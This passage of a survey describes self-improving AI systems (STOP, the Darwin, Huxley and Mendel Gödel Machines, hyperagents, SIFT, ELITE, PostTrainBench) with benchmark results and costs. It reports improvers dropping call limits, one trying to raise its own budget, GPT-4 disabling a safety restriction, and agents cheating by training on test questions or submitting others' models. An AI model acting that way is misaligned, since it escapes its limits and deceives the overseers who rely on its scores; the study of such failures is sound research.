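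The finished program looks sophisticated but has a flaw. It keeps a list of the three best solutions and loops over them as if to improve each one, but it writes its prompt once, before the loop starts, so every request contains the original program. It therefore samples repeatedly from the same starting point, with the temperature going up and down, though it looks like a beam search. It could still score well, because repeated sampling works. The meta-utility rewards an improver for its results, so a part that does nothing can remain as long as it does no harm.

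### Weaker models

The same loop failed with weaker models. Zelikman and colleagues ran it 25 times with GPT-3.5, the cheaper OpenAI model of the time. Only three runs (12 percent) improved by at least 3 percent, and average performance fell. With Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, performance also fell, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 suggested genetic algorithms and local search, much as GPT-4 did, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some of its strategies were harmless to a short solution but badly damaged an improver. One replaced text in each line with a small probability, so a longer program was more likely to be damaged. In other runs, most of the changes did harm, and the loop selected an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, after which it could make no further progress. Mixtral declined slowly because it mostly made small changes that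 did little harm, such as rewording the prompt, adding documentation or caching results.

Before any self-improvement, the seed scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65 percent) than with GPT-4 (61 percent). GPT-4 tended to write ambitious programs that ran out of time, such as one that trained a small neural network for a thousand passes over the data. So a model's score with the seed did not predict whether it could improve the seed. This comparison covers only three models and one main task, and it does not settle whether there is a general threshold of capability.

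### Loopholes in the score and the rules

An improver that selects programs only by their scores will also exploit mistakes in the scoring. The first scoring program for the parity task counted matches between predictions and correct labels, then divided by the number of test strings. This worked only if the predictions were in a simple list. Some generated programs returned them in a different shape, and the reported accuracy was more than 1000 percent. If one list is a row and the other a column, NumPy, the Python library that did the counting, compares every item in the first with every item in the second. With 20 test strings, that makes 400 comparisons. Even random guesses match in about 200 of them, and dividing 200 by 20 gives an accuracy of 1000 percent. The scoring code printed in the paper flattens both lists before comparing them.

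Rules were no more reliable than scores when they were part of the code being revised. Zelikman and colleagues first wrote the limits on model calls into the seed's prompt, but later improvers often dropped them, citing "simplification". While nothing enforced the limits, most early programs obeyed them, but those that ignored them scored better and were selected. At least one program tried to create a new copy of the language-model object with a larger budget. The researchers responded by moving the limits into the description of the utility function, which the improver can read but does not rewrite. GPT-4 also switched off a safety restriction in under 1 percent of 10,000 improvers it generated.

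### Limits

The researchers did not think STOP's scaffolds were better than those that experts write by hand. They pointed out that STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a bad round can lead to further decline. Some later self-rewriting agents keep an archive of versions instead. The researchers also worried that the experiment depended on a closed model that OpenAI might withdraw, and at least some users have since lost access to it. Make's *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from a company that sells automation software, lists the exact version used in the experiment among those its customers can no longer select. Requests for it now go to GPT-4.1.

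Zelikman and colleagues call it a fundamental limit that the model's weights never change. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* counts STOP among the systems whose gains this caps, because rewriting the scaffold can improve results only as far as the frozen model allows. Zelikman's team thought someone might plausibly add training to the loop, since OpenAI had begun letting customers fine-tune some of its closed models (train them further on their own examples).

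STOP also needs a score that takes little computation, because each round calls the utility function many times. A parity program takes at most a couple of seconds to test. The researchers therefore left out SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source software. A single SWE-bench problem is a noisy guide because it is either solved or not, and running every candidate improver on a large set of problems would have cost too much in 2023. They expected such runs to become affordable as smaller models improved and computing got cheaper.

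## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Later researchers tested self-rewriting programs on real software bugs, a test that had been too expensive for STOP. In their systems, one coding agent solves programming tasks from a benchmark and also edits its own scaffold. The benchmark score measures how well the agent programs, and most of the researchers also treat it as a guide to how well the agent edits itself. The model stays frozen, as in STOP.

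### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known system of this kind. The system tests whether a rewrite helps, whereas the original Gödel machine would prove it. It also keeps many variants at once, as biological evolution does.

It starts with one deliberately simple agent that has two tools. One runs typed commands. The other displays, creates and overwrites whole files, so changing a single line with it means rewriting the entire file.

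Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, a store of all the earlier agents that still work. The program picks parents at random, in proportion to this weight:

*w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and *n* is the number of working children it has. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 1/5, or 0.10. An agent that solves only 40 percent but has no children gets 0.27, so the program picks it nearly three times as often. A weak agent's weight is small but never zero, so the search can always return to an old branch.

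In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then analysed the parent's logs to diagnose its failures, although the paper describes the parent as doing this itself. o1 read the parent's code, the log of a failed task, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests, which the agent never sees while it works. It then proposed one general improvement, worded like a feature request to a software engineer. The parent carried out that request on its own code, producing a child. Because o1 had seen the private tests, it could in principle have passed on the answers, but the researchers read the logs and changes and found no sign of this.

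Testing happens in stages to save money. Each child first tries 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code try 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40 percent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents so far tries another 140. Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds, with one new agent per round. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of SWE-bench tasks that people have checked are solvable, the score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of 225 exercises in six programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote all the edits and also solved the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solved the Polyglot tasks. The best SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's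 maintainers had reproduced, but still behind closed commercial agents.

A human engineer might have added many of the improvements in the first week. The agents changed their editing tool so that it could show a range of lines and replace one piece of text with another. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best one. So, as with STOP, some of the gain comes from using more compute on each task, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that the better agents cost more to run.

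The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost around $350. Testing one on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $5, which is why most later papers rely on Polyglot.

The agents could not change the model, the benchmark, the diagnosis prompt, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The researchers say the design could extend to an agent rewriting its own training script, but they left this for future work.

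### Whether better coding means better self-editing

The system depends on the assumption that an agent with a higher benchmark score should make better edits in the next round, because the benchmark measures how well it programs and editing an agent is a programming task. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the starting agent wrote every edit. They also ran one version without the archive and another that always chose the highest scorer as parent.

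| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, each round edits the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Each round edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Scores were 11 points higher on SWE-bench and 10 points higher on Polyglot when the improved agents did the editing than when the starting agent did all of it. In the full SWE-bench run, 51.3 percent of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the starting agent did all the editing. This supports the assumption, but the comparison held only the number of rounds equal. The full run cost more than twice as much as the version with a fixed editor, which cost about $10,000, and nobody tested the fixed-editor version with the same budget as the full run.

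The Polyglot result is harder to interpret, because Claude edited the agent's code while o3-mini solved the benchmark tasks. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best Polyglot agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, against 32.0 percent for the starting agent, a difference of about three tasks out of 225. The new scaffold hardly helped Claude with Polyglot, so it is not obvious why it would have made Claude much better at editing the agent, unless its changes help more with editing than with short exercises.

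The version without an archive made almost no progress, because one bad edit spoiled everything that came after it. The archive made it possible to recover from bad edits. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored below their parents, in rounds 4 and 56.

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a simpler system that appeared at about the same time as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also has a single agent that solves tasks and edits itself, but each round starts from the best agent found so far. The last row of the table shows Zhang and colleagues' imitation of this approach, which scores about 10 points lower than their own system on SWE-bench. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) lists a smaller gap on Polyglot, where both systems used the same small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. The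 starting agent scored 20.0 percent, Robeyns and colleagues' system 25.1 and the Darwin Gödel Machine 27.1. By those figures, building on the best agent accounts for most of the gain, and the archive adds two points.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors parents with high scores. But an agent that programs well may not produce better descendants, for example because its code has become so tangled that every further edit breaks something. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore chooses parents based on how well their descendants have done.

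*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the program's rule for choosing which agent to edit. For each agent, the program adds up the tasks solved and failed by that agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists would call a clade. It then draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the clade's success rate, and edits the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wider when there are few results, so an agent whose clade has had little testing still has a chance of being chosen.

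Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its children 10 of 40, while agent B has solved 9 of 20 and its children 28 of 40. The Huxley machine will usually choose B as the parent, even though A's own score is higher, because the clade totals are 37 of 60 for B and 22 of 60 for A.

It also tests agents one task at a time, and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a fixed power below one, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.6, for instance, 200 tests would allow about 24 agents.

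A low-scoring agent can have excellent descendants. The two dips in the Darwin run are one example. Fu and colleagues describe another, in which an agent that ranked below several others on accuracy became the parent of the highest scorer. An agent's own score can therefore be a poor guide to how well its descendants do, though these examples don't show how often this happens.

The Huxley machine's measured advantage over the Darwin machine is mostly speed. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran both on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three runs each, the Darwin machine averaged 86.7 percent in 43.2 hours, and the Huxley machine averaged 88.3 percent in 15.7 hours. Each ran about 800 task tests, but the reported rates imply that the Huxley machine spread them over roughly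 59 attempted edits and the Darwin machine over 25. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, and only one run each, the Darwin machine scored slightly higher, at 50.0 percent to 48.3.

One weakness of the Huxley method is that different agents face different tasks. Fu and colleagues observed that an agent could score well simply because it drew easy tasks.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

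In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the diagnosis prompt, which was about fixing coding agents. This works less well for tasks other than coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, will not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by putting the improvement procedure inside the code that the agent may edit.

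A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including itself. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It can see the results of earlier tests and the number of rounds left. The benchmark, the model and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing which earlier versions to modify stay fixed.

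This freedom brought no gain over the Darwin machine on coding. Across five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, against 30.7 for the Darwin machine. In one of the other tasks, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In another, it wrote a reward function, the formula that defines the goal for a simulated four-legged robot as it learns. The agents practised by writing reward functions for walking, and the final test was to write one that got the robot's body as high as possible.

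The table gives median scores on the final tests after 100 rounds.

| System | Paper decisions | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin machine as published | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin machine with a diagnosis prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents clearly beat the published Darwin machine, but their lead over the version whose prompt an engineer had rewritten by hand was not statistically significant. In effect, the system automated what the engineer had done. The starting score of zero on paper decisions is also misleading, because the starting agent's only failure was not giving its answers in the required format. Part of the improvement came from learning to use that format.

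Zhang and colleagues then tested directly whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents. They froze the meta agents of hyperagents from these runs and gave each one 50 rounds to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent had a median gain of 0.0 over five runs, and its best was 0.13. The meta agents from the earlier runs had a median gain of 0.630. To find out whether the meta agent or the task agent was responsible, the researchers also transferred each one separately. The meta agent alone gave a gain of 0.620, and the task agent alone 0.100.

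This is the best evidence from any of these systems that a procedure for making improvements can improve and remain useful elsewhere. The experienced meta agents had created a log of scores across generations and a file of notes on what had worked. One note recorded that the previous change had over-corrected, so that the agent now accepted 94 percent of papers. But the advantage was mainly a head start. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, those that began with the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference within the margin of error.

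In a smaller experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents. They began with random choice and, in every run, soon arrived at versions of a standard formula that balances high scores against options that have rarely been tried. Their average score across paper decisions and robot rewards was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was significant.

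A 100-round run on the two tasks used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including 33 million for writing the changes.

### Comparing agents to find the fault

An edit can only be as good as the diagnosis behind it, and the Darwin and Huxley machines base each diagnosis on the log of one failed task, although the archive holds many more. The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way as the Huxley machine, but it often gives the model two logs instead of one. The logs may come from the same agent on two different tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure. They may also come from two agents on the same task, ideally one that failed and one that succeeded. The failing agent then tries to identify what the other did differently and build that behaviour into its own code, without copying the other agent's code.

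Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. With only the log of that failure, any of the ten could be at fault. If another task fails for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, the fault must be in one of the three. If the language model picks one of the possible parts at random, and repairs the faulty part 60 percent of the time when it picks correctly, the second log raises its chance of a successful repair from 6 to 20 percent. In simulations, the Mendel machine reached good agents faster than the Huxley machine whenever a second log made repairs more likely, and performed about the same when it did not.

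Liu and colleagues then ran both machines with an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, giving each 200 task tests and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the starting agent solved 68.3 percent, the Huxley machine 73.3 percent and the Mendel machine 78.3 percent. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the same three scored 50.8, 77.9 and 93.2 percent. The two machines took about the same time, 40 to 44 hours on Polyglot and 93 to 96 hours on SWE-bench, using eight high-end graphics processors.

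The improved Polyglot agent also did better on unfamiliar benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro it solved 26.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 16.7 percent for the starting agent and 13.3 percent for the Huxley machine's agent.

One result gives reason for caution about the size of these gains. When the Mendel machine could compare one agent's logs from different tasks but could not compare different agents, it scored 74.6 percent on Polyglot, three points below the Huxley machine. Either comparing a single agent's logs does some harm by itself, or results vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many times they could repeat the search.

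### Asking a model which agent is better

Testing is the main expense in all these systems. In Fu and colleagues' setup, writing an edit cost $0.12, while testing the result on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours of processor time. Their method, SIFT, therefore uses another model to compare agents before testing them. This model is given the full code of two agents, without any tasks or scores, and predicts which is better. Comparing each new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones costs about $0.44 in total.

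To turn these verdicts into a ranking, SIFT uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their matches. It assigns each agent *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> so that the chance of *i* beating *j* is

θ<sub>i</sub>/(θ<sub>i</sub> + θ<sub>j</sub>)

An agent with strength 3 should beat an agent with strength 1 three times out of four. SIFT then favors parents that rank highly with the judge and on the tests, and that it hasn't already used many times. Much of its speed comes from editing promising agents further without waiting for their test results.

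With o3-mini solving the tasks and GPT-5.4 as judge, SIFT raised the full Polyglot score from 14.2 to 35.1 percent, and three repeat runs ended between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. The Darwin machine had reached 30.7 percent after 80 edits, while SIFT made at most 30 edits. The paper gives two costs for this setup, about $87 and $150. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, SIFT reached 31.1 percent, slightly above the Huxley machine's 30.5 percent, in under seven hours and for $34.

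The judge accounts for only part of SIFT's performance. With o3-mini doing the tasks, SIFT reached 29.8 percent without a judge. It reached 31.6 percent with GPT-5 mini as the judge and 35.1 percent with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than o3-mini.

The judge's verdicts were more useful on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 long and varied tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The starting agent averaged 29.2 percent over three full tests. The agent with the best score during the search averaged only 28.1 percent, so its earlier score reflected luck rather than ability. The judge's favorite averaged 36.7 percent. The judge had read the top scorer's code and found that its main new feature, a step for checking its own work, was switched off by default, which no test score could have revealed.

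### Combining changes without task scores

Ren, Rong and colleagues went further and removed task scores from the loop entirely. Their method, ELITE, has the model suggest seven different improvements to the current agent and build each one into a separate copy. The model then reads the seven programs, works out which changes complement, duplicate or contradict each other, and writes a single new agent that combines the compatible ones. In one case, the new agent combined one program's ability to read the complete output of a command with another's ability to report whether the command had succeeded.

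The remaining automatic checks confirm that the new agent starts, can call its tools and has changed only what it is allowed to change. If the agent fails any of them, its parent stays in place for the next round. Without these checks, the final agents averaged 59.4 percent on SWE-bench Pro, slightly worse than the starting agent.

The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs. All three methods worked from the same starting agent. Scores are percentages.

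| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 | – | – |
| Darwin machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE came close to the other two methods on SWE-bench Pro, even though they chose their agents using the same 60 tasks that produced the final scores. On the two benchmarks that none of the methods had used, only ELITE clearly improved on the starting agent. The researchers also tried testing the seven children on 30 of the Pro tasks and keeping the best one each time. This raised the Pro score to 91.7 percent, but its scores on the other two benchmarks were lower than ELITE's. Much of what a search gains by selecting on a fixed set of tasks may therefore apply only to those tasks.

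In the run that Ren, Rong and colleagues examined most closely, the first new agent raised the Pro score from 60.0 to 81.7 percent, and the later rounds added only five points. Six of the seven children in that first step scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent, so almost any sensible change greatly improved this starting agent. The seventh scored only 3.3 percent, but the damage did not carry over to the combined agent, even though ELITE had no access to that score.

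### What a different model would bring

All of these gains came with the model held fixed. Some of the papers also tried a different model in the same scaffold, which shows how much a new model would have achieved without self-editing. Scores are again percentages.

| Benchmark and system | Original model → new model | Starting agent, original model | Starting agent, new model | Improved agent, original model | Improved agent, new model |
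|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, Darwin machine | o3-mini → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.2 | 35.6 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Darwin machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet → Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.0 | 19.0 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks), Mendel machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B → DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.3 | 45.0 | 78.3 | 75.0 |

On Polyglot, changing the model raised the score more than the entire search did, and the improved scaffold then added only about one point. SIFT's results are similar. Fu and colleagues give a Polyglot score of 34.7 percent for GPT-5 mini, the model that wrote the edits in their o3-mini runs. With GPT-5.4 as judge, their o3-mini agents scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent, so the search had brought the weaker o3-mini up to roughly the level of GPT-5 mini.

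Switching to a newer Claude didn't improve the starting agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, but it raised the improved agent's score by 9.5 points. The starting agent's clumsy file editor probably held back both the old and new models. In the Mendel machine's starting agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse than Qwen, but it nearly caught up in the improved agent, which suggests that the original scaffold suited DeepSeek badly.

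The choice of model can still matter more than self-editing. In Ren, Rong and colleagues' experiments, the starting agent solved 33.3 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks with Qwen-3.7-Plus, and the best of the three methods raised this to 50.0 percent. The same starting agent solved 60.0 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash before any self-editing.

ELITE also raised scores with a much stronger model, which leaves less obvious room for improvement. Ren, Rong and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 5.5 on mini-swe-agent, an established agent built by other developers. After ten rounds, the agent's score had risen from 71.7 to 83.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.0 to 78.0 on SWE-bench Verified, and from 72.0 to 78.0 on Polyglot.

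## From rewriting code to training a new model

In several of the experiments above, switching to a different model raised the score more than self-editing did. But a company had already trained each of those models. To make such gains by itself, a seed improver would have to train the new model, which is a different kind of work from editing a scaffold.

An agent can improve its file-editing tool by finding the relevant lines of code, changing them and running the result. A model's weights contain no such lines, and the models that edited their own weights in November 2026 made only small corrections. To get a substantially better model, an agent has to write the training data, the training code, the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), the reward functions, and the evaluations for choosing between versions. A training program then uses a great deal of compute to turn all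 this into weights. The program resembles a compiler, except that it may run for weeks and nobody can tell from the source code how good the result will be.

Companies usually train a model in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Post-training turns the base model into a useful assistant with far fewer examples and usually much less compute. Most experiments with agents have therefore focused on post-training, or on pre-training very small models.

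### What an agent can write, and what its mistakes cost

Training data is the easiest place to start, because a language model can write it directly. The model can also find, filter and mix existing datasets. Ren and colleagues distinguish three sources of training signal: examples the model writes, feedback it gives on its own answers, and experience it gathers by acting in an environment.

With a handful of examples, an agent can train a small model and test the result in under a minute. Training on a full post-training dataset takes hours, so one mistake can use up most of the time available. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to teach a small model to program, and it started training on 203,178 examples. The run hit a time limit after almost six hours, with 38 percent of the work done. It cost only about $15 at the processor rental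 prices the paper quotes, $2.50 to $3 an hour. The agent then tried sets of 20,000 and 30,000 examples, and the model's score on a programming benchmark rose from 0 to 37.3 percent.

Changes to the training code can affect how far the weights move at each step, how many examples the program processes at once, or how the processor does the arithmetic. An agent can try these changes on a small model within minutes. At the same prices, a failed five-minute run in autoresearch costs about 25 cents. But a setting that helps a small model may not help a large one, or may harm it.

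A new architecture usually requires training from scratch, because the old weights no longer fit the network. Tests on small models can identify promising designs within hours, but a design that then fails at full size can waste weeks of computation on thousands of processors.

Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from a reward function, like those the hyperagents wrote for a simulated robot. For a language model, an agent might write a program that checks answers to math problems. The reward tends to rise during training whether the model is learning mathematics or learning to fool the checker, so the agent needs a separate test to tell the difference. A bad reward function can ruin the whole training run.

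Mistakes in evaluations can take even longer to discover, because the scores look good. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of experiments that raised an internal score from 0.84 to 0.93, but raised the score in an outside competition only from 0.84 to 0.85. By then, the agents had spent much of a round of expensive training runs on the wrong target.

Shi and colleagues also estimate that a training run for a model with 30 billion weights costs about a thousand times as much as one for a model with 124 million, the size of the smallest GPT-2. They offer the figure to illustrate scale, not as a measurement. An agent can repeat an experiment on the small model until the effects of luck average out, but every repeat on the large one requires another full, expensive training run.

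### Making training cheaper

Karpathy's autoresearch uses a simplified version of the training code from nanochat, his small open-source project for training a chat model. In early 2026 he left an agent running for about two days on a 12-layer nanochat model. Fortune reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. Each lowered the model's error in predicting text it had not seen in training. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes, and they carried over to a 24-layer model. The time nanochat needs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

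This made training cheaper but did not produce a better model, because the target was still the level of GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate from January that such a run took 3.04 hours on a machine with eight processors and cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for the original GPT-2. At that hourly rate, the agent's changes saved only about $5 per run. Training time had already fallen by a third between January and the start of the experiment.

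One objection is that ordinary tuning software, which searches systematically through numerical settings, would have found most of these changes faster. Karpathy replied with examples from a second round, in which he told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a community project for training a similar small model as fast as possible. The time fell again, to 1.65 hours. Much of the second round was more tuning, but the agent also tried changes to the architecture, some of which helped.

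The ideas for the second round still came partly from people. The company Prime Intellect noticed the same dependence in about 10,000 agent runs on a related challenge, which holds the model, data and architecture fixed. Agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Claude Opus also repeatedly stopped working, while Codex kept going but could spend hours on the same few settings.

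Agents have become much better at this kind of work when the goal is precise. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test the company repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

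Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so nobody should expect a 52-fold gain in real training. Comparing the models with each other and with the human researcher is more informative because they all start from the same code. Like autoresearch, the test measures how much more efficiently the same model can be trained.

Code that trains a leading model has much less waste left in it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs and an automatic scorer to select the best. One program it improved was a kernel, a low-level routine for a single operation on a chip, that multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the grids into smaller blocks, which made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time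 by 1 percent. Judging by these figures, the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so even a perfect kernel could not have saved much more than 5 percent.

Saving one percent of a very expensive training run is still worthwhile, and in this case a model helped to train later versions of itself. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, treats the speedups from AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotal evidence of how far agents can accelerate AI research, and considers them alongside benchmarks and studies of how much AI speeds up people's work.

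### Models that write their own improvements

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2024), of the Japanese company NEC, had a model produce better models without training them. In *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?*, they used model merging, which combines the weights of existing models by arithmetic. They started with *M*<sub>0</sub>, an open model with 7 billion weights, and three related models, *C*<sub>1</sub> to *C*<sub>3</sub>, which other people had trained on mathematics, programming and science. Subtracting the weights of *M*<sub>0</sub> from those of each related model gives a list of differences:

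τ<sub>j</sub> = *C*<sub>j</sub> − *M*<sub>0</sub>

A function *a* then combines the three lists, and adding the result to *M*<sub>0</sub> gives the new model:

*M*<sub>new</sub> = *M*<sub>0</sub> + *a*(τ<sub>1</sub>, τ<sub>2</sub>, τ<sub>3</sub>)

People had already designed several such functions, including a weighted sum. In this experiment, a copy of *M*<sub>0</sub> wrote them in Python, 3,000 in each round, of which typically only 100 to 300 ran. The researchers used these to build merged models, tested the models on practice problems, and trained the copy to favor functions like the top 3 percent over functions like the bottom 10 percent. The trained copy then wrote the functions for the next round.

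The table gives scores in percent on two benchmarks, GSM8k (school math problems) and MATH (competition problems).

| Model | GSM8k | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| *M*<sub>0</sub> | 70.1 | 0.5 |
| Best merge with a human-designed function | 71.9 | 8.5 |
| Best merge, round 1 | 75.8 | 7.0 |
| Best merge, round 2 | 76.0 | 7.5 |
| Best merge, round 3 | 76.1 | 8.5 |

These are better models, but nearly all of the gain on GSM8k came in the first round, before the copy had received any training. On MATH, the later rounds helped more, but only brought the score level with the best human-designed function. The search for human-designed functions was also much shorter. For the weighted sum, the researchers tried 27 combinations of mixing ratios, while the model wrote hundreds of working programs.

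The best functions also worked on models other than the ones the copy had written them for. When used to merge three new models, they reached 78.8 percent on GSM8k, while the weighted sum reached 71.4 percent even after the researchers had tuned it for those models. One of the new models scored 75.5 percent by itself.

The share of good functions increased from round to round, which suggests the copy was learning to write them. But the researchers also lowered the temperature from 1.2 in the first round to 0.85 in the third. Programs written at a lower temperature often contain fewer errors, so the change in temperature may explain part of the increase.

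In this design, one model gets better at mathematics and a different model gets better at writing functions. Each new function is applied to the original *M*<sub>0</sub>, and the merged models never write functions.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT presented SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion weights read a passage and wrote statements that followed from it. A training program updated the model on those statements, and the researchers tested whether the updated model could answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds. The researchers then trained the original model to write more statements like the ones that had led to the best answers.

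After two rounds of this training, models trained on its statements answered 47.0 percent of the questions correctly, up from 39.7 percent before. When GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, wrote the statements, the figure was 46.3 percent. So the model became better at one part of its own training. But when it trained on a series of passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones, which is a serious problem for a system meant to accumulate improvements.

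### Agents that post-train small models

In SEAL, people had already written the training program and decided what the model should learn. Rank and colleagues designed PostTrainBench to test whether an agent can manage all of post-training. The agent gets one of four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one of seven benchmarks, a single high-end processor and ten hours. It has to find or write its own data and code. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model. Another language model checks for cheating, and a run that breaks these rules gets the base model's score.

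In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent over the 28 combinations of model and benchmark. The base models averaged 7.5 percent, and their makers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1 percent. Part of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since the base models reached 18.1 percent when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt.

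The gains were uneven. In function calling, where a model has to write a correct request to a piece of software, the Opus agent raised the average from 1.5 to 75.9 percent. In competition mathematics, the increase was only from 1.7 to 5.0 percent. In one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on function calling, compared with 67 percent for Google's own post-trained version. But Google had trained its version for many uses, while the agent had trained for only one. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or submitting a model that someone else had post-trained.

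An attempt by the Opus agent cost a little over $50, about half for the agent and half for the processor, which is cheap enough to repeat. Scores have risen quickly. The conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports a best score of 27.9 percent. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, list 33.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 on a revised version of the benchmark. That score closes 60 percent of the gap between the base models and the official versions, compared with 36 percent for Opus 4.6. On one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 44.8 percent for the official version.

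In Gao and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored higher still, at 36.4 percent. In 10 of its 28 runs, it trained the small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, which the rules allow. Distillation works well when a better model already exists, but an agent building a successor to the best available model has none to copy.

### An open research problem

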